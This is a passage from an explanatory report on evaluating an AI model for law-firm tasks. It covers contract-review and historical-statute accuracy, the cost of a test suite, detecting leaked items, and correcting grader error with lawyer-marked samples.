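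Contract review is a reasonable first job for the model, which scores 90% on it, as long as a lawyer checks the result, but questions about past or multi-state law are not, because it scores only 40% on them.

The setup, rather than the model, might be the cause of the 40%. Prior and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on questions that depended on an older version of a German statute. It reached the right outcome on 35% without tools, 64% with web search and 81% when the software supplied the text in force on the relevant date. The figure without tools is probably too low, because the researchers instructed Claude to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if they were insufficient, but provided none. Claude declined 25 of the 113 questions. Still, the gain over web search suggests that the firm should connect a database with dated versions of statutes and run the task again before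 ruling it out.

### Making the suite cheaper

At the four lawyer-hours per item that Drozdov and colleagues needed, 560 items would take 2,240 hours, more than a year of one lawyer's time. The 200 public items among them help detect a leak, but they add nothing to the estimate of the model's ability, because subtracting the leak cancels out the model's results on them. Writing 200 more private items instead would have improved the score.

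The firm could get a more precise score from the 150 answers that lawyers marked. If the sample has the same mix of tasks as the suite, the lawyers' verdicts alone give a weighted total with a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 7 points when the firm corrects the grader's verdicts on all 500 answers. The PPI++ method, which uses the grader only to adjust the lawyers' score, would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

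A smaller firm could therefore write 150 private items from recent matters and have lawyers mark every answer. Writing the items would take about 600 hours, and the score would need no correction for grader error or a leak. But the suite would be too small to choose between similar models. If two models disagree on 20% of the items, the firm could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Lawyers would also have to mark 150 new answers for every model the firm wants to test.
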